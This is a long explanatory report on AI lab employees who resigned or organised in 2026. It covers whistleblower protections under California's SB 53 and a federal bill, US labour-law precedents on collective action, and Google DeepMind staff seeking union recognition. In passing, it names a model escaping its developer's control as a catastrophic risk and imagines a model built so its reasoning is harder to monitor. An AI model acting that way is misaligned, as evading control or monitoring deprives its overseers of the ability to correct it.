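OpenAI had largely granted the first request for its former staff two weeks earlier. The fourth request was much harder for a company to accept, because an employee would in practice decide when the other processes had failed. The signers argued they needed these commitments because ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

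### What whistleblower law covers

California has partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish certain employees for reporting certain dangers, or use contracts to prevent such reports. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties.

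| | SB 53 (California, in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, as introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal the technology |
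| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Federal officials, Congress, or people with authority inside the company |

The federal bill went to the Senate's labour committee, and members of the House introduced a companion. The bill will not protect anyone unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. If that has not happened when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

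SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The employee must reasonably believe that a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control. Someone who feared a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would need grounds to think the next one could cause harm on that scale. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it is of little use to employees who object to a Pentagon contract.

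In court, an employee who meets these conditions need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief their directors at least quarterly. This channel resembles the one in the second request of "Right to Warn", except that reports go to the company's own officers and not to an independent body.

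Another California law protects employees of any kind who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. These laws still don't protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law if their job isn't covered or the danger falls below the catastrophic threshold. The federal bill would protect many of these employees, since its "substantial and specific danger" doesn't have to be illegal or kill any particular number of people. Neither text gives employees a general right to go to the press.

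Legal protection also helps only after an employer has identified the whistleblower. The writer Scott Alexander says on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that companies check how many times each employee opened a document before it leaked, because someone agonising over a leak is likely to reread it. He also says whistleblowers often give themselves away by complaining internally first, since the company can connect the complaint to the later disclosure. This is a problem for the fourth request in "Right to Warn", which expects staff to try other processes before going public. Alexander recommends first using a personal device to contact Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice.

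### Four resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February. "The world is in peril," he wrote in an open letter quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). He criticised Anthropic mildly and in general terms, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also said that he had achieved what he wanted there and was proud of his work on internal transparency. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) connects the letter to the Pentagon's ultimatum and to Anthropic's loosening of its main safety policy. That connection is a guess, because the quoted passages mention neither event, though both came within weeks of his departure.

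Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same month over advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" and that OpenAI now had a reason to exploit it. The company had promised to label advertisements and to keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig compared OpenAI to Facebook and did not expect the promises to last, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). The same argument could be used to doubt that a company will keep its safety commitments under commercial pressure, although her complaint was not about military use or loss of control.

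Two co-founders of xAI also left that week. They said friendly farewells and issued no public warning, although Elon Musk implied he had pushed them out. Articles about safety staff "quitting in droves" sometimes count departures like these, which makes the dissent look larger than it was.

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in September. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon told The New York Times, in remarks carried by The Irish Times, that no single event had led him to resign, though incidents such as the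 Hugging Face break-in had added to his worry. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped," he said.

Sofia Liguori, who worked at Google DeepMind on helping electrical grids route power efficiently, resigned in October with a letter to colleagues titled "Stay Human". Her main reason was Google's military work, including Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government. She said she could not talk about building AI for humanity's benefit while her company was "complicit in a genocide". HR NEWS notes that Israel strongly denies committing genocide and that Google denies its technology harms civilians.

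Liguori tried to change DeepMind from inside before leaving. She had considered not returning from maternity leave, but a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with the people organising a union there, and she stayed another year and helped them. She left after concluding that petitions weren't enough, and said that staff should have gone on strike.

None of the four would have had an easy claim under SB 53 for what they said in public. Sharma probably had a qualifying job but described no specific danger. Hitzig's concern was far below the law's catastrophic threshold. Coxon trained models, which probably puts him outside the group of employees who may report, and he posted publicly instead of writing to the attorney general. Liguori worked in London. British law is broader in one respect, since it can protect any worker who reveals a danger to health or safety,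 even if the danger breaks no law. Employers can't use a contract to remove that protection. But the law sets much stricter conditions for telling the public than for telling an employer or regulator, and the worker must disclose facts, not just opinions.

### What Coxon's colleagues did

After the resignation, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his post in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some began planning how to raise awareness of the risks.

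Several people then spoke publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Julie Steele of OpenAI called on companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone.

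Nolan points out that dramatic resignations are common in the industry, but that Coxon's was unusual because current employees confirmed parts of his account. Coxon drew the attention, and Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there, could vouch for what he said.

Executives responded within days. Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On the Saturday, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Staff had been pressing for this since July, so Coxon was not solely responsible, but he probably affected the timing.

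His post, his first on X, had more than 700,000 likes and 140 million views within about a day, according to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*. In the TIME article *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) treated the resignation as the moment that brought AI safety to public attention. Later resignations may not have the same effect. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's mathematical results had already made the public more receptive. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. In the newsletter's view, nobody planned a mass campaign or foresaw how far the post would spread.

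The newsletter also argues that the episode did harm. The most widely repeated claim was that AI might kill everyone, which the newsletter considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. It warns that people who want faster development may now dismiss every safety concern as delusion, including more immediate ones such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. Someone who resigns in public has little control over which part of the message people repeat. Coxon's own appeal to other researchers was fairly moderate. He asked whether they should "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving.

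### The case for leaving and the case for staying

The dispute sharpened when Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI discuss it. SURA, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that companies, countries and individuals must all stop even if their rivals carry on. On this view, employees must resign whether they work on safety or on making models stronger, even if they think their company is better than its competitors.

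Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on Plan C, his term for muddling through without one. Under Plan C, it matters greatly whether the people building the most capable systems care about alignment. If those who do have all resigned to raise awareness, the companies will be left with people who care less.

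The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agrees that Plan A will probably fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that Plan C would suffer if every worried employee left. But he doubts that one more resignation does any harm. He expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help both plans, because people who raise the alarm as they leave make others take the danger seriously. He also denies that SURA is a consensus and says that very few people hold the full version.

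His simpler, moral argument is that someone who believes they are helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He doesn't accept "someone else will do it anyway", because it would excuse almost anything. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, saying, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined the company, a sellout.

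Part of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander estimated the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thought a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. A careful employee who stays can do a lot of good if Alexander is right, but mostly helps the company reach the danger sooner if alignment is close to hopeless on that schedule.

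The choice also depends on the person's job. A researcher who makes models stronger speeds up the race every day, while a good safety researcher may not. But a company can point to its safety staff as evidence that it is responsible. Safety staff can't easily remove that evidence by leaving, because much of the ordinary work of making models behave as customers want can pass for alignment research.

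Unvested shares can make the case for staying look better than it is, and colleagues can't easily tell how sincere someone's reasons for staying are. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to accuse him of profiting from the company he criticised.

Staying only answers the moral argument if the person uses the position. Alexander has since put more weight on this, arguing on Astral Codex Ten that frontier researchers are so scarce that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave together, their company would want to negotiate. They could ask it to bring in independent evaluators by a fixed date, as companies promised in September, or to reveal how it divides its computing power. They could also make the company's promises more believable, because people inside could protest if it broke them.

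Alexander's most ambitious idea is an agreement between staff at different companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers wanted to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise do it first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse as well. If both groups refused, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could still build such a model, and that the agreement might be borderline legal.

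Nobody has tested whether a dozen researchers have this much power. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests that scarcity doesn't protect everyone. A threat to leave is also more convincing from people whose departure would delay the next model than from people whose work managers see as a cost.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is the main group trying to organise those who stay. It started as a small side project. Its stated aims are to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Alexander says it supports interested employees and is looking into ways of organising that might borrow from the labour movement without creating a formal union. Neither he nor The Irish Times says how many members it has, so it is unclear what share of the industry's staff it represents.

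People who stay also keep seeing what their company is doing. Law professor Kate Andrias's main argument for organising is that workers can recognise risks before regulators or the public can (Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*). A former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months. A resignation is therefore most useful soon after it happens, while organising takes time. Alexander thinks there may not be much time, because AI could start to replace these researchers as early as 2027.

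Leaving and staying can also support each other. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants staff to object loudly inside the company and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks companies give way partly for fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys. If so, objections from inside carry more weight when managers have recently seen someone leave over the same issue.

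A resignation can also be conditional. At least one Anthropic researcher has said that they would probably quit if they believed that many people at rival companies felt the same way. A release number solves the same problem for a petition. Employees at several companies could privately promise to leave, or to stop some part of their work, once a set number at each company had made the same promise. Keeping that promise would be a much greater sacrifice than having one's name published, so organisers would need to know how many people would follow through.

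## What American labour law protects

Scott Alexander's advice to AI staff who stay depends on the law as well as on how hard they are to replace. In November 2026 he argued that they should form unions, or looser groups with a name such as "research council". Most of his legal claims concern the National Labor Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1935 to protect private-sector employees who act together over their work. He claims that:

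- two employees acting together have legal protection, even if they have never won an election or obtained recognition;
- their company can't fire them for joining the group, planning demands or striking over working conditions;
- many safety demands are also about working conditions, so the Act covers them;
- staff can strike over other safety issues too, but the company may then fire them;
- a formal union gains the right to bargain but loses some freedom to campaign on wider causes;
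- unions at rival companies can agree to slow down with less antitrust risk than the companies themselves would run.

He is mostly right about informal groups but too optimistic about pacts between staff at rival companies. He also doesn't discuss whom the Act covers, and the Act excludes some of the most influential staff.

### Acting together without a union

Section 7 of the *National Labor Relations Act* gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Section 8 forbids employers to interfere with those rights or punish people for using them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, publishes the official text.

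To have this protection, employees must act together, and they must act over their interests as employees. The Board explained what acting together means in *Meyers Industries*, a case it decided in 1984 and again in 1986. People who complain only for themselves don't qualify, but one person can qualify by speaking for colleagues or trying to get them to act. Jacob Coxon came closer to this when he asked other researchers whether to call for different conditions than Evan Hubinger did when he published his own estimate of the risk of extinction. (Coxon had already resigned, so he had no job left to protect.)

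In *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), the Board chose to consider all the circumstances, rather than use a checklist, when deciding whether someone acted with or for colleagues. Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel and chief prosecutor, listed the decision in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) among those she will ask the Board to revisit.

*NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962) is the case that helps Alexander most. On a bitterly cold January morning in 1959, the furnace failed in a Baltimore machine shop. Seven workers, who had no union, walked out, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The Supreme Court sided with the workers. They had made no formal demand before leaving, but the Court thought requiring one would be unfair to people with no representative to present it. It also refused to consider whether walking out was sensible.

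The Baltimore workers had no officers and no name for their group, and AI researchers wouldn't need them for protection either. But the Court also said that the Act does not protect unlawful or violent acts, strikes that break a contract, or conduct so disloyal as to be "indefensible". A freezing workshop is clearly a working condition, whereas researchers who walked out because a model was too good at hacking would have to show that their walkout was about their work as well as the public.

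Protection from dismissal also does not guarantee strikers their old jobs. Under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), a company may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, as Alexander acknowledges.

### When safety is a working condition

The Supreme Court read "mutual aid or protection" broadly in *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper mill wanted to hand out a union newsletter in nonworking areas of the plant, and the company objected to two of its four sections. One section asked readers to write to their legislators to oppose adding a "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that make union membership compulsory, to the state constitution. The other criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage, although everyone at the mill already earned more than the proposed minimum.

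The company argued that section 7 covers only disputes over things the employer can change. The Court rejected this by seven votes to two. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Lewis Powell wrote that employees keep their protection when they use "channels outside the immediate employee-employer relationship", such as appeals to legislators, and when they support employees of other companies. But Powell assumed that at some point the link between an action and employees' own interests becomes "so attenuated" that section 7 no longer applies, and he left it to the Board to decide where that point is.

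*Eastex* helps people who sign open letters. Staff at more than one company signed the July letter, and it went to the government, but the signers would not lose their protection for either reason. They might lose it because of the letter's subject, since the text is about society's need for time and never mentions their jobs.

The Board has more than once distinguished complaints about employees' own conditions from complaints about other people's safety. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline because their nursing home was too hot for its residents. The Board held that the Act did not protect the call because the nurses made it for the residents, not for themselves. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers wrote to a school committee to oppose a new contractor. The Board held that the Act protected drivers who wrote about their pay and conditions,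 but not those who wrote only about the children's safety or the contractor's record. A researcher who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon is in much the same position as the nurses.

Alexander gets around this by pointing out that AI which improves itself would automate AI researchers' own jobs. Being replaced by a machine affects an employee's interests about as directly as anything can, and it is a familiar concern of the labour movement. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, for example, argues that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI. If the July signers had asked the government to pace automated AI research partly because it threatened their livelihoods, they would have had a much stronger claim to protection under *Eastex*.

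Staff would have to mention jobs from the start, however, because a company could dismiss the argument as an excuse if they first raised it after someone had lost a job. Some signers would also dislike presenting a danger to everyone as a matter of job security, particularly those with enough shares to retire. Alexander admits that the argument has limits, and he doesn't expect a court to count the destruction of the world as a working condition just because it would also destroy the workplace.

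### Criticising the employer's product

AI staff who go public usually say that their employer's product is dangerous, and employees have lost legal protection for milder criticism. During a contract dispute with their employer in 1949, some technicians at the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out about 5,000 leaflets. In them, they mocked the company's new television station for its old films and lack of local programmes, and asked whether the company considered Charlotte a second-class city. They didn't mention the dispute. The company fired them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals, describing the leaflets as a disparaging attack on the company's product with no stated connection to a labour complaint.

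Workers who publicly criticise their employer's product are more likely to be protected if they mention their labour complaint, but they can still lose protection. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minnesota wanted paid sick leave, and put up posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' sandwiches. The franchise, MikLin Enterprises, fired six of them. The National Labor Relations Board ruled for the workers, but in 2017 a federal appeals court reversed that part of its decision, holding that the attack on the food was disloyal enough to lose protection even though the posters explained the dispute.

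AI staff can reduce this risk by linking their criticism to a demand about their own work, getting the facts right and leaving out trade secrets. Saying "We need protection when we report failed safety tests" is safer than saying "our model isn't safe". If a company has already published the failure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, repeating it is less risky.

Since September 2026, staff have also had to be more careful about how they behave during protected activity. In *Lion Elastomers*, the Board confirmed that a single test now governs discipline for abusive conduct during such activity, whether at work, online or on a picket line. According to Mondaq's *The NLRB Goes On A Lion Hunt*, the general counsel must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that it contributed to the decision to discipline. The employer can still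 win by proving it would have punished the same misconduct even without the protected activity.

Suppose a researcher joins colleagues in an office channel to protest about workloads and calls a vice-president a murderer. Under the previous rules, the Board would have given weight to the setting and the provocation. Now the company will probably win if it has disciplined other people for similar insults, and lose if colleagues who insulted each other over football kept their jobs.

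### Who counts as an employee

Many researchers are what the Act calls professional employees, people whose work is mainly intellectual and needs advanced specialist knowledge. The Act covers them, and the Board can't put them in a bargaining unit with non-professional staff unless a majority of the professionals vote for it. But the Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and the Supreme Court has held that it excludes managers too. A company doesn't break section 8 if it fires someone in one of these excluded groups for joining a strike.

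A supervisor has authority over other employees in any of a dozen ways, including hiring, firing, promoting, disciplining or assigning them. The authority must require independent judgement, and an effective recommendation counts as much as a decision. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006) the Board added that directing colleagues makes someone a supervisor only if the employer holds them accountable for how those colleagues perform. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who is a supervisor. Whether the Act covers team leaders such as Samuel Marks depends on whether they mostly suggest experiments or also effectively decide who gets hired and promoted.

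The exclusion of managers comes from *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), a case about 25 employees who bought parts for an aircraft company. The Court held that the Act leaves out everyone who forms management policy and puts it into effect, even if they have nothing to do with labour relations. It sent the case back to the Board, which decided that the buyers had too little discretion to be managers.

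In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) the Court applied the exclusion to highly educated professionals. It held, by five votes to four, that Yeshiva's full-time professors were managers because together they decided what the university taught, how it graded and, in effect, whom it admitted. But the Court also noted that architects and engineers who serve as project captains remain employees, even though they plan their team's work and direct and evaluate its other members. A researcher who designs experiments for a model that executives have decided to build resembles a project captain, unlike a chief scientist who chooses which models to build.

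Many researchers now spend more time directing AI agents than people. That shouldn't make them supervisors, because the definition refers to authority over "other employees", and software isn't an employee. A company might have more success arguing that they are managers, since managers don't need subordinates. It could say that someone who decides alone how thousands of agents use very expensive computers is setting company policy. The researcher could reply that they are only spending a budget on an assigned project. The cases above all predate such agents, so either side could find support in them.

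*Yeshiva* also creates a problem for staff who want a say over releases. In its 2014 Pacific Lutheran University decision, the Board said that professors count as managers only if they actually control important decisions or management almost always follows their recommendations. Serving on a research council that advises on releases and is often overruled would not change an employee's status. If the council won a real veto, the company could argue that its members had become managers and lost the Act's protection.

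Staff would also have to set up the research council that Alexander suggests. Section 8 forbids an employer to dominate or financially support a labour organisation, and the Act defines the term broadly enough to include a staff committee that deals with management over working conditions. A supportive executive could let members meet during paid hours, but couldn't design and fund the council.

### What a company has to discuss

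The law can protect employees from punishment without requiring their company to negotiate with them. A company has to bargain only when a union represents a majority of a bargaining unit, and only over what the Act calls "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". It must then meet and negotiate in good faith, but it doesn't have to agree to anything.

In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) the Supreme Court separated these compulsory subjects from voluntary ones, which either side can refuse to discuss. Neither side can hold up an agreement to get its way on a voluntary subject. Business strategy is usually voluntary, as *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) shows. A cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects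 on the staff, but not over ending the contract. Google could cite this ruling if a union wanted to bargain over ending a Pentagon contract.

The table applies these cases to six demands that AI staff have made or might make. No court has ruled on these demands at an AI company, so the answers are matters of judgement. The middle column covers staff who press the demand together, with or without a union. The last column assumes they have a recognised union.

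| Demand | Does the Act protect staff who press it? | Must the company bargain over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rules | Likely, since they limit when the company may punish staff | Probably |
| A right to decline a project | Likely, since it concerns assignments and discipline | Probably |
| Safety team staffing | Doubtful; stronger as a complaint about workload than about the model | Over workload, probably; over the research programme, probably not |
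| Outside audits | Doubtful; stronger if auditors check how the company treats staff who report dangers | Over audits of models, probably not |
| A halt to a training run | Probably not; doubtful if the demand is about automating the signers' jobs | Over the halt, probably not; over the effects on jobs, yes |
| An end to military sales | Probably not | Probably not |

Whistleblower rules are the easiest demand to defend, because they would protect staff whom SB 53 does not cover and because they concern discipline, which unions have long negotiated. Asking for a right to decline projects is also fairly safe, but an employee who refuses assignments before the company agrees to such a right may lose legal protection, even if colleagues refuse too.

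For the harder demands, staff can often ask for a version closer to their own work. Those who object to military sales, for example, could demand a transfer away from military projects without loss of pay. This would not stop the sales, and a union member concerned mainly about the people the weapons would be used against may think it misses the point. But the company couldn't lawfully punish staff for making this demand, and enough transfers might make a contract harder to staff.

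Alexander is right that employees can strike over something else. Congress has not made it a crime for researchers to stop work over extinction, and their main legal risk is usually dismissal. He is less accurate in saying that formal unions have less freedom to campaign on wider causes. The newsletter in *Eastex* came from a recognised union, and American unions lobby openly on many subjects. *Borg-Warner* restricts what unions can insist on in bargaining, not what they can campaign for. The Act's most important restriction on unions, the ban on secondary boycotts, also applies to many informal groups.

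### Agreements between staff at rival companies

Two AI companies that agreed to delay their models would risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Employees have an exemption from this ban. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not a commodity, and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court held that unions are exempt when they pursue their own interests and do not combine with non-labour groups.

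A union loses its antitrust exemption if it helps businesses restrain trade. In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the electrical workers' union in New York City had persuaded contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and manufacturers to sell only to contractors that also employed them. Equipment from elsewhere disappeared from the city's market and prices rose. The union wanted more work and better wages for its members. The Court thought it could lawfully have pursued these goals by itself, but that it broke the Sherman Act by joining a combination of employers.

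*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is even closer to Alexander's idea. The Court said that a union may, as a matter of its own policy, seek the same terms from every employer. But the union loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those terms on others.

Suppose OpenAI's union asks for a six-month delay, and OpenAI's managers say they will accept if the union can get the same delay at Anthropic. The union agrees to try. If it succeeds, both companies get what they wanted, a delay that also binds their rival. But OpenAI has made an agreement with its union about how Anthropic will run its business, much as in *Pennington*. The exemption is more likely to hold if the managers refuse any such condition and the two unions press separately for the same delay. But a company is then much less likely to accept, because it has no assurance that its rival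 will stop.

Alexander recognises part of this problem. He says his own example, the joint refusal to build a harder-to-monitor model, becomes riskier the more it looks like a private arrangement between the chief executives. He also notes that recognised unions have a wider exemption. That exemption covers some agreements they reach with employers, but the agreements have to stay close to working conditions. In *Local 189 v. Jewel Tea Co.* (1965) the Court allowed a butchers' union in Chicago to stop shops selling meat in the evening, because this determined when butchers had to work. A limit on the size of a training run has no such connection to working hours.

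If the unions lost the exemption, a court would still have to decide whether the agreement restrained trade unreasonably, and the unions could argue that it made a dangerous product safer. But anyone who proved that an unlawful agreement had injured their business could claim three times their losses.

Another risk is the ban on secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. The ban covers any "labor organization", which the Act defines broadly enough to include a research council that deals with management over working conditions, even if the council isn't recognised. A group that never discusses working conditions might fall outside the definition, but it would then find it harder to claim antitrust protection as a union.

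Workers may still lawfully pressure their own employer over their own work. In *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967), carpenters refused to fit doors that a factory had already cut to size, because they wanted to keep the cutting for themselves. The Court held that the ban covers only "secondary" objectives. For the same reason, it does not cover OpenAI staff who strike to change their own assignments.

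A strike over someone else's conduct can be unlawful, even if the motive is moral. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the American dockworkers' union refused to unload Russian cargo. Allied International, an importer of Russian wood, had to renegotiate its contracts and buy much less, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. It sued the union for damages. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the union had carried out an unlawful secondary boycott, because its quarrel was with the Soviet Union and the companies it hurt were neutral. Google might make the same argument against staff who struck over an army's use of its software. They could answer that Google isn't neutral, since it built and sold the software.

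The NLRB's *"Hot Cargo" agreements* explains that, with some exceptions, a union and an employer may not agree that the employer will stop using or selling another employer's products. If Anthropic agreed with a union to stop buying computing power from a particular cloud provider, that clause would probably be void.

Alexander isn't very worried about these risks because he expects weak penalties and thinks a court case might not end before AI matches human abilities. But a court can order people to stop before a trial, and the Act requires the Board's lawyers to prioritize secondary boycott cases and to ask for such an order if they think the charge is true.

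### The Board in late 2026

A researcher fired for protected activity has six months to file a charge with the Board, and can't sue directly under section 8. The general counsel's staff then investigate and decide whether to prosecute, and no court can review a decision not to prosecute. Crystal Carey, general counsel since 7 January 2026, used to represent employers, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026).

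The Board can issue decisions again after almost a year without a quorum. It needs three of its five seats filled, and it fell short in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reported that regional offices still held elections and investigated some charges during that time, and that two new members restored the quorum on the day Carey took office. A third Republican joined in August, leaving three Republicans, one Democrat and an empty seat.

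The president can probably now dismiss Board members as he likes. The Act still allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that Congress could not impose this limit, as Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) explains. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), a blog post, reports that the Supreme Court has since ended such protection for independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Board has four members, so he would have to dismiss two to stop its work again.

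Most of the National Labor Relations Board's employee-friendly decisions from the Biden years still bind employers, but that may change soon. By custom, the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and Republicans have had three since August. *Lion Elastomers* was their first reversal, though only two of them voted for it. Those two said they didn't need a third vote because an appeals court had already thrown out the 2023 rules, leaving no precedent to overturn. According to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026), the Board's one Democrat, David Prouty, objected that this lets "a single court decision" undo years of the Board's work.

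Two of the precedents that Carey opposes matter a good deal to AI staff. *McLaren Macomb* (2023) makes it unlawful for an employer even to offer a severance agreement whose broad terms would require employees to give up their section 7 rights. OpenAI's staff, except supervisors and managers, could have used it to argue against the company's 2024 exit papers. *Stericycle* (2023) treats a workplace rule as unlawful if it tends to deter staff from using their section 7 rights, unless the employer can justify it. Staff can challenge sweeping rules on confidentiality or social media under that test. Carey has told regional offices to prosecute under the existing law until the Board changes it.

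She also wants the Board to narrow what employers must pay. In *Thryv* (2022), the Board required them to compensate staff for all direct and foreseeable financial harm from a violation, but some appeals courts have since rejected this. Her office may also settle a case without the dismissed employee's consent and without full compensation, according to the law firm Proskauer. A researcher with millions of dollars in unvested options could therefore win and still be much worse off than if they had kept the job.

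Staff who prefer a formal union can still ask the Board to hold an election. To win, the union needs a majority of the votes cast, not of the whole workforce. Employees of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, voted 158 to 14 to unionise in September, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*. More than 80 of the Internet Archive's 124 eligible workers have since signed up to unionise too.

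An employer that loses can still delay bargaining. Airport workers at the contractor Unifi Aviation voted for a union in 2025, but the company refused to bargain, arguing that another law applied. The Board rejected that argument three times in early 2026. Carey then put four Unifi cases on hold by referring them to a different agency for its opinion. The union sued her on 30 November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Appointee Accused of Blocking Thousands of Airport Workers* (2026) reported. Workers at all three airports in the dispute still have no contract.

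## Seeking union recognition in Britain: the Google DeepMind case

Google DeepMind's London staff are trying to become the first employees of a frontier AI company to have a recognised union. Google has refused to recognise one voluntarily, but Britain's Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a state body, can order an employer to bargain with a union if enough of its staff want that. Such an order would not oblige Google to bargain over military contracts, the issue that prompted the campaign.

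### From layoffs to weapons

Unions first organised at Google's British offices over ordinary employment complaints. Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, and the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) wanted recognition for staff throughout Google UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. The two unions took a case to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which published the outcome in November 2025, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

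The main grievance at DeepMind was the military use of its AI. At the time of the protests over Project Maven, Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed that promise from its website in February 2025. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had recently sought to join the CWU. A year later Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon, and on 5 May 2026 the organisers asked management to recognise the CWU and Unite jointly.

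According to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), staff wanted Google to end the Israeli and American militaries' use of its AI, restore the abandoned promise, create an independent body to oversee ethics, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Managers had told staff that some of the disputed uses were merely administrative. One employee answered, in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, that such work still made what the employee called Israel's genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

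Other supporters wanted influence more than any single concession. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage through a role in the company's ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### What the 98% measures

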